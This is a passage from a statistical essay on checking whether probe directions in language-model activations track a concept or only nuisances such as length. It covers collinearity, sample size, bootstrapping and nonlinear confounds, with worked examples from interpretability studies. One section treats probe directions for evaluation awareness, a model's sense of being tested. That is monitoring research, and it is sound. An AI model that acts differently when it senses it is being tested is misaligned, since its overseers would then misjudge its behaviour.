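A low VIF is no reassurance either. Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2023), in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, note that omitting a relevant variable lowers the VIFs of the remaining predictors while biasing their weights. Leaving length out of the constructed example cuts formatting's VIF from 2.8 to 1.1 and biases its weight upward, from .10 to .27. In *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2024), they accept O'Brien's main result, but only for a perfectly specified regression, which no nuisance audit can guarantee.

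Cutoffs for the condition number are no firmer. Liao and Valliant mention 10 to 30, while the SAS documentation cites a 1980 textbook for 30 to 100. These cutoffs don't match the rule for VIFs, so the same data can fail one test and easily pass the other. With two standardized predictors, a condition number of 10 corresponds to a VIF of 25.5, and one of 30 to a VIF of 225. It is more useful to report the standard error of the concept's weight, with the VIF beside it to explain its size.

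### When nuisances overlap with each other

Raise the correlation between length and formatting from .80 to .95 and leave every other correlation in the example alone. With 200 texts, the weights and their standard errors (in brackets) are:

| | Correlation of .80 | Correlation of .95 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | .47 (.06) | .47 (.06) |
| Length | .23 (.09) | .42 (.18) |
| Formatting | .10 (.09) | −.11 (.17) |
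| Length and formatting, summed | .33 (.06) | .31 (.06) |
| VIF of concept | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| VIF of length | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| VIF of formatting | 2.8 | 10.4 |

The weight on length nearly doubles and the weight on formatting changes sign, as it did in the earlier regression without the concept label. The negative weight is fragile. It would be zero if formatting correlated with the score at .461 instead of .450, and 200 texts are too few to measure a correlation that precisely. The sum of the two weights stays almost the same and keeps its small standard error. We can therefore estimate precisely how much the score rises when length and formatting increase together, but not how to divide that rise between them.

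Collinearity between length and formatting does not affect the concept's weight. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, that weight depends on the nuisances only through the part of the label that they can't predict. This residual would be the same if the auditor replaced length and formatting with their sum and their difference.

Liao and Valliant explain *variance decomposition*, which shows which weights collinearity affects by dividing each weight's variance among the orthogonal directions of the predictors. At a correlation of .95, the direction with the least spread accounts for 97% of the variance of the length and formatting weights and 3% of the concept weight's variance. The condition number is 6.7, below every cutoff above, although two VIFs exceed 10.

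The protection weakens if the small difference between two near-duplicates correlates with the concept. If the correlation between length and formatting rises to .99 while their correlations with the label stay at .40 and .35, the difference between them must correlate with the label at .35. The concept's weight then drops to .40 and its VIF rises to 1.4, which is still mild.

*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) reports a VIF of 73 for the number of a user's active friends and 67 for an index of those friends' diversity. The overlap was partly built in, because the index can never exceed the number of friends. Gender and number of connections had VIFs of 1.0 and 1.2, which did not change when the researchers removed either of the two overlapping variables. In an audit, the number of lists and the number of list items would overlap in a similar way, since every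 list has at least one item.

Overlap can also move an apparent effect from one nuisance to another. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler, 2026) analyzed brain scans of two people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. It predicted brain activity from an embedding of a spoken description of each photograph, then measured how much features from a vision model improved the prediction. Description length correlated negatively with this improvement in every brain region tested, with correlations between −.05 and −.21.

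They then regressed the improvement on word count, the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total), a measure of repetition, and the size of the embedding. The effect moved to the type-token ratio, and the weight on word count became zero or slightly positive. This doesn't show that length was irrelevant, because longer texts repeat more of their words, which lowers the ratio. Nadolskis and colleagues conclude only that they can't separate the two. The same shift could occur in any audit that includes both measures, as the TruthfulQA audit did. Computing the ratio over a fixed number of words, such as the first 50, would remove much of the overlap.

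### When a nuisance overlaps with the concept

If formatting is ignored and length correlates with the concept label at .95, length and the label each have a VIF of 10.3, and the label's standard error is 3.2 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated.

Suppose the direction again has weights of .48 on the concept and .31 on length, with the same error variance. When label and length correlate at .40, 200 texts give the concept's weight a standard error of .06. When they correlate at .95, the standard error is .17, and the 95% interval runs from roughly .14 to .81. Reducing the standard error to .06 again would take about 1,700 texts of the same kind. The concept's unique share of the variance falls from .19 to .02, so the concept adds almost nothing to the regression beyond length, even though the direction responds to the concept exactly as it did before.

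The sum of the two weights is again precise, .79 with a standard error of .05. That precision was useful with two nuisances, because the auditor could treat them as one block. Here the auditor needs to know how the sum divides between concept and length.

Alam's study of social bias ran into this problem when auditing a method for finding the attention heads (components of a layer that carry information between tokens) that supposedly drive biased answers. Under the method's original prompts, unfair answers were short because they only had to name a group, while fair answers were longer because they explained why they declined. Length therefore predicted the fairness label with an AUC between .878 and .996. Alam rated every head by its contrast between unfair and fair answers, then by its contrast between long and short answers, ignoring fairness. The two ratings correlated at −.950 in a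 Qwen model and −.768 in a Llama model.

The method appeared to have found heads that respond to length, and several further correlational checks were consistent with this. Those checks could provide only weak support because they used data with the same overlap. Regression could not solve the problem either, because removing length from the contrast would have removed the contrast itself. Alam instead added prompts that asked for verbose or terse answers, which supplied the missing long unfair answers and short fair ones. With the prompt held fixed, the score correlated with the unfair label at .39 to .78 under all four prompts, while its correlation with length changed sign.

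A second overlap remained under the terse prompt, between the label and whether the answer named a protected group. The two agreed in 59 of 60 cases, a correlation of .95. Length alone explained .010 of the variance. Adding group naming raised this to .534, adding the label instead raised it to .550, and adding both raised it to .558. The label therefore uniquely explains .024 and group naming .008, with .516 shared between them. With a VIF of at least 10 and only 60 answers, the standard error of either standardized weight is close to .3.

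More answers would not fully remove this collinearity, because Alam's labelling rule marks an answer unfair only if it detects a group name. Separating unfairness from the mention of a group would require a different rule. Until then, the score may track either one.

### Exact overlap

*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) notes that a weight's variance grows without limit as the other predictors come to predict its variable perfectly, even in a large dataset. At the limit there is no longer a single answer. If the standardized label and the nuisance *V* are identical in every text, then

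*b*_C *C* + *b*_V *V* = (*b*_C + *b*_V) *C*

and only the sum of the weights has a definite value. If the sum is .60, weights of .60 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0 and .60, or 5 and −4.4. The VIF and the condition number are both infinite.

Software may return an answer anyway. R's `lm` function keeps whichever variable comes first in the formula and reports the other's coefficient as missing. NumPy's least-squares routine returns the smallest weights that fit, which are .30 for each variable. The same data could therefore give the concept all of the weight, half of it or none, depending on the program and the order of the columns.

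Exact overlap is easy to create by accident: it is enough to draw each level of the concept from a different dataset. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, set out to expose the danger of this common design. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, 750 tasks:

- 250 deductive tasks from LogiQA 2.0, with four answer choices
- 250 inductive tasks from ARC-Challenge, also with four choices
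- 250 abductive tasks from αNLI, which asks for the better of two explanations

A linear probe on layer 32 activations identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy in cross-validation. A probe for the source dataset necessarily reached 100% too, because the two sets of labels were the same. Accuracy remained nearly perfect when the comparison was restricted to the four-choice tasks, so the number of choices was not the only cue.

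Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression to predict each activation from the source dataset, number of choices and response length, and trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

The drop can't support that conclusion. Regressing on source indicators subtracts each dataset's average activation from its own tasks. Since each dataset contained only one type of reasoning, all three types end up with the same average in every coordinate, and a difference-of-means direction computed from the residuals is zero. If the groups are also equal in size, the best-fitting logistic regression sets every weight to zero and assigns each type a probability of one third for every task. Ridge regression only approximates the subtraction, and the training folds don't match perfectly,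 but the residuals still contain almost no signal that the probe can use.

Chance accuracy here means that the regression removed the label, whatever the activations contain. The same procedure would reduce the probe to chance even if the activations encoded the type of reasoning and nothing about format. The probe for the source also fell to about 33.5%, although the datasets plainly differ in format and the probe had identified them perfectly from the original activations.

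Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that including the source may have removed genuine signal along with format. They suggest regressing out only the number of choices and the response length in future work. This would only partly help, because every αNLI task has two choices and no other task does. Regressing out the number of choices therefore also removes the whole average difference between abductive tasks and the rest.

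They report two other results that fit the idea that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. When they compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time. Adding the direction between two types to the activations corrected 40.0% of wrong answers, against 31.7% for random directions, which was not a significant difference (p = .286). But the first result depends on similarity to short hand-written descriptions, and the second on at most 15 tasks. The study's lasting point is that, with this design, a probe could score 100% by recognising datasets, so that score is no evidence that it recognises reasoning.

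### What to do about it

**Combining covariates** works well for nuisances that correlate with each other. When length and formatting correlate at .95, replacing them with the average of their standardized values lowers the proportion of variance explained from .442 to .435 and raises the concept's weight from .47 to .49. The auditor loses the separate weights for length and formatting, which were already unreliable.

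Two ratings of the concept by different judges should also be combined. If they are entered separately, each coefficient is adjusted for the other rating, so it measures how the score relates to the concept with the concept held fixed. O'Brien gives the example of two school achievement tests in one regression and calls this the *partialling fallacy*, a term from a 1968 paper by Gordon. But combining a nuisance with the concept label would defeat the purpose of the audit, which is to separate the two.

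The penalty in ridge regression makes the weights more stable but also biases them. It pulls the weights of overlapping predictors towards each other, which is harmful when one of them is the concept. Suppose a score responds only to length, with a weight of .60, and length correlates with the concept label at .95. With a penalty equal to a tenth of the number of texts, ridge regression gives length a weight of .39 and the concept a weight of .19. The direction would then appear to track the concept, even though the score responds only to length. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* observes that collinearity matters much less for prediction than for interpreting weights. Ridge regression is therefore better suited to prediction than to an audit, which is done to interpret the weights.

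Dropping a variable changes the concept's weight much more when the variable is collinear with the concept than when it is collinear with another nuisance. In the example, dropping formatting moves the concept's weight only from .47 to .48, and length's weight then covers both nuisances. Dropping a length variable that correlates with the label at .95 raises the concept's weight from .48 to .77, because it absorbs nearly all of length's effect, and shrinks its standard error from .17 to .05. The new weight precisely estimates how well the score tracks concept and length together. O'Brien objects to automatic dropping for this reason.

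The remaining option is to collect texts that reduce the overlap, and few are needed. In the original 200 texts, label and length correlate at .95. Adding 20 texts that are one standard deviation above average on the label and one below on length, and 20 with the opposite pattern, lowers the correlation to .63 and the VIF from 10.3 to 1.6. If the new texts follow the same regression, the standard error of the concept's weight drops from .17 to .06. Adding 40 texts of the original kind would reduce it only to .16, and reaching .06 with such texts would take nearly 1,500 in all.

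*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used this approach in building a question set called ConfabQA. A probe for whether a model answers correctly is usually trained on easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff and unanswerable questions about events after it. "Correct" and "before the cutoff" are then almost the same label, so a probe could succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. ConfabQA adds obscure questions from before the cutoff that the model is likely to get wrong. The researchers could then fit the probe to pre-cutoff questions alone, where the cutoff can't explain any accuracy above what always guessing the more common answer would achieve. They also required the probe to beat a classifier given only features of the question, such as its year, length and keywords.

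New texts chosen to remove one overlap can introduce another. Nadolskis and colleagues first compared written captions of about 10 words with spoken descriptions of about 41. In brain areas that respond to places, adding vision features improved the prediction more for captions than for descriptions, by a correlation of .012 and .015 in the two people. They then joined four captions together to match the length of a description, and the difference reversed to −.031 and −.023. But four captions come from four people and tend to repeat one another, so the matched texts differed in authorship and redundancy instead of length. Alam's verbose and terse prompts separated length from the label, but the prompts themselves also affected the score.

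## Small samples and unstable estimates

The correlations in the constructed example are exact, but a real audit has to estimate them from a sample, and estimates from a few dozen texts have wide margins of error. If an audit of 40 texts found the example's partial correlation of .50 between score and concept label, adjusted for length and formatting, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from .22 to .71.

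### Intervals for the main quantities

Fisher (1924) worked out how this statistic varies from sample to sample in *The Distribution of the Partial Correlation Coefficient*. For normally distributed variables, a partial correlation given *q* covariates behaves like a raw correlation from a sample with *q* fewer texts. Penn State's *Multivariate Conditional Distribution and Partial Correlation*, a course chapter, sets out the usual interval. First transform the estimate *r* to a scale on which its error is nearly normal:

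*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], with standard error 1 / √(*n* − 3 − *q*)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of *z*, and its ends are converted back to correlations with *r* = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1). In the example, *z* is .552. With 40 texts and two covariates, the standard error is 1/√35, or .169, so the interval for *z* runs from .220 to .883, which converts to correlations of .22 and .71. With 400 texts, the correlation interval is .42 to .57. Narrowing it to about .10 on either side requires about 220 texts, and .05 requires about 865.

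The same chapter tests whether a partial correlation differs from zero with

*t* = *r* √[(*n* − 2 − *q*) / (1 − *r*²)]

With 40 texts, this gives 3.5, and p is about .001. That is enough to show that the example's score tracks the label beyond length and formatting, but not whether the relationship is weak or strong.

Small samples give even less reliable results for weaker associations. With 40 texts and two covariates, a partial correlation has to exceed .32 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true value is .20, an audit will detect it less than a quarter of the time, and any significant estimate will be at least 60% too high. If only the significant results from a collection of small audits are reported, directions will look better than they are.

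Each added covariate reduces precision as much as losing one text would, whatever its VIF. The loss is trivial with 400 texts, but with 40, adding ten covariates would widen the example's interval to [.16, .74].

The label's unique share of the variance has an interval too. Course notes from the University of Vermont give a formula that is exact only for infinitely large samples, and pass on the advice to use it "judiciously" with 60 to 200 cases and freely above 200. A similar large-sample calculation works for shared variance. Applied to the example, with length and formatting as one block of nuisances, they give:

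| Quantity | True value | 95% interval, 40 texts | 95% interval, 400 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation of score and label | .50 | .22 to .71 | .42 to .57 |
| Variance unique to the label | .187 | 0 to .38 | .13 to .25 |
| Variance shared by label and nuisances | .173 | 0 to .34 | .12 to .23 |

For the unique share at 40 texts, the lower end of the interval from the formula is slightly below zero. A negative share is impossible, which shows why the formula needs larger samples, but the interval's width is still about right. An auditor with 40 texts can't tell whether the shared part is negligible or a third of the variance in the score.

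### R-squared and irrelevant covariates

An irrelevant covariate still matches some of the noise in the score by chance, so it raises R-squared. If none of *k* covariates has any relation to the score, the expected R-squared is

*k* / (*n* − 1)

With 40 texts and ten irrelevant covariates, the expected R-squared is 10/39, or about .26. Length and formatting happen to truly explain the same share of the variance in the example. A test at the 5% level could distinguish the ten covariates from noise only if R-squared exceeded .43.

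Suppose the auditor in the example adds ten irrelevant covariates alongside length and formatting. With 40 texts, the share of variance that the nuisance variables appear to explain rises from about .29 to .48. The label's unique share drops from about .19 to .14, because the new covariates also match part of the label by chance. The direction looks far more contaminated, although neither it nor the texts have changed.

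*Adjusted R-squared* corrects for the number of predictors:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

Adjusted R-squared estimates how much variance the regression would explain if its weights were the true ones. Cross-validated R-squared, the average R-squared on held-out texts over several splits, measures how well the weights estimated from this sample predict new texts. It is lower because errors in the estimated weights make the predictions worse.

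| Expected value | R-squared | Adjusted | On new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example's three predictors, 40 texts | .48 | .43 | .40 |
| Example's three predictors, 400 texts | .45 | .44 | .44 |
| Ten irrelevant covariates, 40 texts | .26 | 0 | −.36 |
| Ten irrelevant covariates, 400 texts | .03 | 0 | −.03 |

Adjusted R-squared is the natural choice for describing what makes up a score. It also does not change dominance rankings. Azen (2000), in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons*, showed that criteria of this kind give the same comparisons between predictors as ordinary R-squared. The two regressions in each comparison have the same number of predictors, so they incur the same penalty.

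Held-out figures can make nuisances look weaker than they are, whereas ordinary R-squared errs in the opposite direction. Braun (2026) demonstrated this in *Excess Separability* with simulated activations from two sets of 200 items that differed only in a nuisance. The test compared how accurately a probe and a classifier given only nuisance features could separate the sets, and treated any excess accuracy in the probe as a sign of a difference beyond the nuisance. As the number of nuisance features grew from 96 to 1,200, the nuisance classifier's held-out accuracy fell from .652 to .570, because 200 items per set were too few to fit so many weights well. The probe's best layer then appeared to outperform the nuisance features, and the false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 99%.

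A long list of covariates can make a direction look contaminated in an ordinary regression and clean in a cross-validated one. Choosing a short list in advance avoids both problems.

### Bootstrapping ranks and shares

A *bootstrap* estimates sampling error without a formula. The analyst draws *n* texts from the sample at random, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits every regression, records the quantity of interest, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval. The same resamples work for both the commonality table and the dominance weights.

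Rankings need this treatment most. In the example, length correlates with the score at .50 and formatting at .45, and length completely dominates formatting. If the variables are normal, formatting will have the higher correlation in about 28% of samples of 40 texts, 10% of samples of 200 and 3% of samples of 400. In those samples length will not completely dominate formatting, and an auditor who relied on the ranking would match on the wrong nuisance variable first.

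Software for dominance analysis usually reports a *reproducibility* figure. R Documentation's *Bootstrap Analysis for Dominance Analysis* describes it as the degree to which bootstrap samples reproduce the pattern in the original sample. That pattern can be that predictor *A* dominates predictor *B*, that *B* dominates *A*, or that neither dominates. A reproducibility of 1.00 may therefore mean that neither predictor dominated the other in any resample.

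Soares (2025), in *Exploring predictors' importance in binomial logistic regressions*, gives an example that includes all these cases. Soares used six environmental variables to predict where a bird species occurs on a tropical island, fitted the model to 1,678 survey points, and bootstrapped the results (100 times, judging by the printed proportions). Remoteness completely dominated land use in the full sample and in 99% of resamples. Neither land use nor altitude dominated the other in the full sample or in any resample. Neither remoteness nor distance to the coast dominated the other in the full sample, but this result held in only 54% of resamples, and remoteness dominated in the other 46%.

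The comparison is so unsettled despite the 1,678 points because the bird was present at only about 62 of them, judging by the model's reported deviance. With a 0/1 variable, the number of cases with the rarer value limits the precision. An audit of 2,000 replies, 60 of them deceptive, has the same problem.

Reproducibility is not the probability that a ranking is true, because every resample comes from the same original texts and a fluke in those texts carries over to most of the resamples. In simulations, Azen compared four ways of drawing conclusions about dominance. Three used the distribution of differences in R-squared. The fourth, which used the distribution of the probability that one predictor dominates another, detected dominance too readily.

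A good way to compare two shares is to bootstrap the difference between them. *A Primer on Dominance Analysis* (2024) rightly warns that shares of 21% and 23% may not really differ, but it advises checking whether their separate intervals overlap, which is too strict. For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors, although a gap of 2.8 is already significant. Shares from one regression also aren't independent, and a bootstrap of the difference takes that into account.

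A bootstrap resample of 40 texts contains only about 25 different texts on average. A regression with a dozen covariates therefore overfits the resample even more than it does the original sample, which makes the bootstrapped R-squared values too high.

### Pairs and repeated prompts

The bootstrap assumes that the units it resamples are independent. The two texts in a contrastive pair are not independent, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and often a length. The auditor should therefore resample whole pairs rather than single texts.

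Resampling single texts instead of pairs can make the standard error look too large or too small. Suppose the two members of each pair differ in the concept label and their regression errors correlate at .60. Much of the error in the label's coefficient then cancels within pairs, so the true standard error is √(1 − .60), or .63, times the estimate from resampling single texts, and using that estimate understates the evidence for the concept. For a covariate that both members share, such as question difficulty, the errors add up. The true standard error is then √(1 + .60), or 1.26, times the estimate from single texts, so using that estimate overstates the evidence about difficulty.

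Permutation tests should also preserve the pairing, by swapping labels at random within each pair rather than shuffling them across all the texts.

Replies to the same prompt form a cluster, and a *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole prompts, each with all its replies. Suppose an auditor collects 20 replies to each of 20 prompts, the label is the same for all replies to a prompt, and the errors of two replies to the same prompt correlate at .30. The variance of the label's estimated weight is 1 + 19 × .30 = 6.7 times what it would be if the errors were independent. The 400 replies provide about as much information about the label as 60 replies to 60 different prompts.

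### Texts that built the direction

An audit needs texts that were not used to build the direction. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a difference of means can separate its own training texts even if the activations are pure noise.

Suppose each group has *g* texts. Each activation *a* in the concept group enters that group's mean with a weight of 1/*g*, so the score *d* · *a* includes (*a* · *a*)/*g*. This term is always positive. For texts in the other group it enters with a minus sign. The concept texts therefore score higher merely because they helped to build the direction. For pure noise, the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations of the score, is about

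√(2*D* / *g*)

where *D* is the effective number of dimensions, meaning the number of equally variable, independent coordinates that would have the same effect. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so *D* can be far below the 4,608 coordinates of Gemma 2 27B. Even with *D* at only 100, the resulting correlations between score and label are substantial:

| Texts per group | Gap on training texts | Correlation with label, training texts | Expected correlation, new texts |
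|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 standard deviations | .85 | 0 |
| 200 | 1.0 | .45 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.3 | .16 | 0 |

As in Li and colleagues' retracted pilot, adjusting for nuisance variables can't reveal this error. The leak even makes those variables look less important, because it adds variance that only the label can explain.

Held-out texts should differ from the texts used to build the direction in topic and template as well as wording, because a paraphrase shares most of the original's peculiarities. If the auditor also chooses the layer with the best result, they should do so on a third set of texts, separate from the building and audit sets. When texts are scarce, one can build the direction on four fifths of them, score the remaining fifth, and repeat until every fifth has been scored. This produces five slightly different directions, so it tests the procedure for building a direction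 more than it tests any single direction.

The direction is itself an estimate. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied directions that separate examples of a concept from randomly chosen examples. They proved that the variance of such a direction falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, for both differences of means and trained classifiers, and they confirmed the pattern on images, text and tabular data. They held the concept examples fixed, though these are usually scarcer, averaging about 50 per concept in one widely used image dataset. Adding random examples does not reduce the error from having so few concept examples.

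Whether an audit should include this error depends on the claim being tested. For a monitor already in use, the direction is fixed, so resampling the audit texts is enough. Testing a claim that some recipe produces clean directions also requires accounting for the variation between directions, so each resample must redraw the texts used to build the direction and recompute it. In Braun's simulations, a bootstrap that left out this variation by keeping the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of runs, above the intended 5%, while a permutation test that refitted the probe gave them in 2.0% to 2.5%.

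### A correction more variable than the null

Braun's study concerns benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. The idea is to train a probe to tell suspect questions from comparable ones that the model has not seen. If it succeeds, the model may be representing the suspect questions as familiar. But the probe may also pick up differences in wording, so Braun built a correction for them:

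1. Train probes at every layer and combine their accuracies with weights that sum to zero, so that the result reflects how accuracy changes with depth.
2. Split the unseen questions into two groups at the extremes of a surface feature. Search for a split that the probe finds about as easy, at the embedding layer, as the real comparison.
3. Compute the same combination for this placebo comparison, in which familiarity can play no part, and subtract it from the first.
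4. Compare the result with a null distribution obtained by shuffling the labels and refitting the probes.

In simulations with known answers, the correction kept false alarms close to the intended rate. Braun then ran it on two language models with 1.4 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had planted a random subset of a benchmark's questions in the models' training data, 7 times for one model and 50 times for the other. Braun audited each model twice, once on the full question record and once on the question alone. One of the four results was significant (p = .0075).

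The null distribution did not include the variation in the placebo correction, which depended on a random split. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the standard deviation of the correction was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution across the four audits. Adding this variation to the null raised the p-value from .0075 to .0745, and Braun did not conclude that there was contamination. The significant result was also doubtful because it came from the model that had seen the questions 7 times, while the model that had seen them 50 times did not show one, and because using the question alone reversed the sign.

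For the significant audit the ratio was 1.31. Independent variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65, times the original. Eight seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so even if they count as independent draws, the corrected p-value could reasonably lie anywhere from about .03 to .20. Averaging the placebo over many splits would probably have reduced the extra variance, but not the part that comes from having a limited set of unseen questions.

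The problem did not appear in the simulations because their surface feature was closely correlated with the property that made the items differ. On real text the feature was only a rough proxy for that property, so the split was nearly arbitrary.

A nuisance audit can understate its uncertainty when it estimates a correction in one step and applies it in another. Suppose an auditor estimates a slope of .50 for length from 40 calibration texts, then uses it to correct the scores of two other groups of 100 texts whose average lengths differ by one standard deviation. If the auditor treats the slope as exact, the corrected difference between the groups has a standard error of .12. But the slope has its own standard error of .14, and including it raises the total to .19. For a corrected difference of .30, p rises from .014 to .11. Fitting the groups and length in a single regression accounts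 for this uncertainty. If the steps stay separate, the bootstrap has to repeat all of them, including the calibration.

### Thirty-six framings of one contrast

The wording of the contrast is another source of variation, one that collecting more texts doesn't reduce. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions for evaluation awareness, a model's internal sense that someone is testing it. Researchers build these directions by contrasting prompts that announce a test with prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each, such as a trial under human oversight or a private everyday chat, and paired them to make 36 framings around identical task texts. Each framing gave a direction for each of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

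Noël used the common measure, which takes 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment, computes how far the direction's AUC is from .5 at every layer, and keeps the largest value. Two earlier studies had disagreed on whether this value rises or falls with model size. Noël could produce either answer by choosing the framing. The correlation between this value and the logarithm of model size ranged from −.99 to +.94, and was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes weren't just noise from the choice of scoring prompts. Slopes from separate halves of those prompts agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of .87 for the full set.

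Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the measure. Much more came from the interaction of model and framing, which means that different framings ranked the models differently. Noël summarized the consequences with a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in the comparison between models that reflects stable differences between them:

reliability = *V*_M / (*V*_M + *V*_MF / *k* + *V*_MI / *b* + *V*_E / *kb*)

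Here *V*_M is the variance between models, *V*_MF and *V*_MI are the variances of the model-by-framing and model-by-item interactions, *V*_E is the remaining error, *k* is the number of framings, and *b* is the number of blocks of scoring items. Adding items shrinks only the terms divided by *b*. With one framing and unlimited items, reliability rises only to .021, because *V*_MF is not reduced and is about 46 times *V*_M. With unlimited framings and the study's number of items, reliability reaches .541.

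The directions themselves show the same pattern. Two directions from the same framing but separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of .9995, while directions from different framings averaged .37. A single task text recovered a framing's direction almost exactly, so an auditor who added hundreds more would get a very precise estimate of a direction that depends largely on the wording.

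Noël also tested directions without concept content. One of the earlier studies had released 204 contrastive pairs and computed its direction as the average difference within pairs. Noël randomly flipped the signs of these differences before averaging, which keeps the pairs intact but removes any consistent meaning. Under the same scoring rule, the randomized directions scored, on average, 70% to 116% of the published values. For the largest model, the published value was .190, and the randomized directions scored .220 or .203, depending on the prompt format.

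An empty direction can score this well for two reasons. First, the testing prompts were mostly multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts were real user requests, so a classifier given only which words occurred could separate them with an AUC of .993. Almost any direction that responds to format will therefore separate them to some extent. Second, the measure takes the best layer and ignores the sign, so the score is the best of 24 or more results and chance alone can raise it. The right baseline is the score that empty directions get under the same rules, because .5 is much too low.

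These percentages come from four related models and from framings that Noël wrote to differ, so they shouldn't be treated as constants. In two other model families, the same reliability coefficient ranged from .012 to .263. But in every family, the models accounted for little of the variance, and their interaction with framing was larger than their interaction with items. About nine framings would bring reliability to the conventional .80, on the generous assumption that models differ as much as published scores suggest. The 36 framings don't directly measure the effects of length or tone, but a nuisance audit of one direction also depends on the framing used, since a direction from one framing may track length when a direction from another framing of the same concept does not.

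### What counts as one observation

The sample size in all these formulas is the number of independent units, and the unit depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to draw.

| Conclusion | One observation |
|---|---|
| This direction's score tracks the label in texts of this kind | One text, or one prompt with all its replies |
| The score separates two versions of the same text | One pair |
| This way of building directions avoids tracking length | One direction built from its own texts and framing |
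| Larger models have cleaner directions | One model, measured with several framings |

Tokens are almost never separate observations. A reply of 500 tokens has one label, and averaging over its tokens produces one score. Using more layers doesn't increase the sample size either, since neighbouring layers have similar activations. Alam's 220 answers came from sixty questions, so sixty is the safer sample size to use when calculating a confidence interval.

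Choosing the unit before collecting data can save a lot of work. The earlier example had 20 prompts with 20 replies each. Using 100 prompts with four replies each would also give 400 replies, but the variance would be 1 + 3 × .30 = 1.9 times that of independent texts. The collection would then provide about as much information as 210 independent texts, instead of 60. Neither collection would add much support for a claim about a method for building directions, because both would test only one direction.

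## Nonlinear nuisance effects

Regressing a direction score on length leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with length, but they can still depend on it. Let length *L* be standard normal, and suppose that the score and the concept label each draw 40% of their variance from *L*² and are otherwise unrelated:

*S* = √.40 *Q* + √.60 *e*₁

*C* = √.40 *Q* + √.60 *e*₂

Here *Q* is *L*² rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent noise. Very short and very long texts tend to have high scores and high labels, so score and label correlate at .40, entirely because of length. But neither correlates with *L*, because the high values for short texts offset the high values for long texts. The partial correlation formula therefore subtracts 0 × 0 from .40 and divides by 1, which leaves .40, and an auditor would conclude that length explains none of the association. Adding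 *L*² as a covariate reduces the partial correlation to zero.

More texts would only make the estimate of .40 more precise. The problem is how far the two regressions miss the true curves. Write *f*(*L*) for the average score of texts of length *L* and *f̂*(*L*) for the regression's prediction, and *g* and *ĝ* for the same quantities for the label. If score and label are unrelated among texts of the same length, the covariance of their residuals is the average of

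[*f*(*L*) − *f̂*(*L*)] × [*g*(*L*) − *ĝ*(*L*)]

In the example, both errors equal √.40 *Q*, so their product averages .40. The average would be zero if either regression were correct, so a curved effect of length on the score does no harm if the label depends linearly on length.

### Curves, thresholds and interactions

Length is unlikely to have a perfectly symmetric effect, but more realistic shapes also give misleading results. In every row of this table, the same nuisance effect accounts for 40% of the variance in each of the score and the label, which have nothing else in common, so the correct partial correlation is zero.

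| Shared nuisance effect | Covariates in the linear regression | Partial correlation | Term that brings it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | Length | .40 | Squared length |
| Effect that saturates with length | Token count | .22 | Logarithm of token count |
| Jump when a text has any bullet list | Number of list items | .20 | 0/1 indicator for a list |
| Sentiment, but only in long texts | Sentiment and a 0/1 indicator for long texts | .25 | Product of the two |

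For the saturating effect, each doubling of length adds the same amount, so an increase from 100 to 200 tokens adds as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000. The figure of .22 assumes a median of 200 tokens, with about two thirds of the texts between 74 and 544. For lists, half of the texts have no list items, and the rest are equally likely to have any number from 1 to 20. For sentiment, half of the texts are long, and sentiment is unrelated to length. With 400 texts, even a partial correlation of .20 would be highly significant.

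Linear adjustment removes part of the last three effects. *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting* (2026) describes a similar pattern in simulations with a hidden confounder. A linear correction worked best when the confounding was linear and could still help when it was mildly curved, but strong nonlinear confounding could remain even when its linear part was weak.

Sentiment could plausibly have a U-shaped effect. Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, scored sentences by projecting their embeddings onto the difference between the means of positive and negative examples. The scores correlated with human ratings at .64 to .70. But neutral sentences lay, on average, to one side of the straight line between negative and positive ones, which gave the embeddings of one literary collection a banana shape.

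If a direction for another concept pointed partly towards that side, it would separate neutral texts from both positive and negative ones. A single sentiment rating would miss this effect, but separate indicators for each class, such as the five in Arena's *Sentiment Control*, would capture it. Lyngbaek and colleagues tested only one embedding model, so it is unclear how strongly the activations of large language models bend in this way.

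### Plots, logarithms and splines

A residual plot is the simplest way to find a curve:

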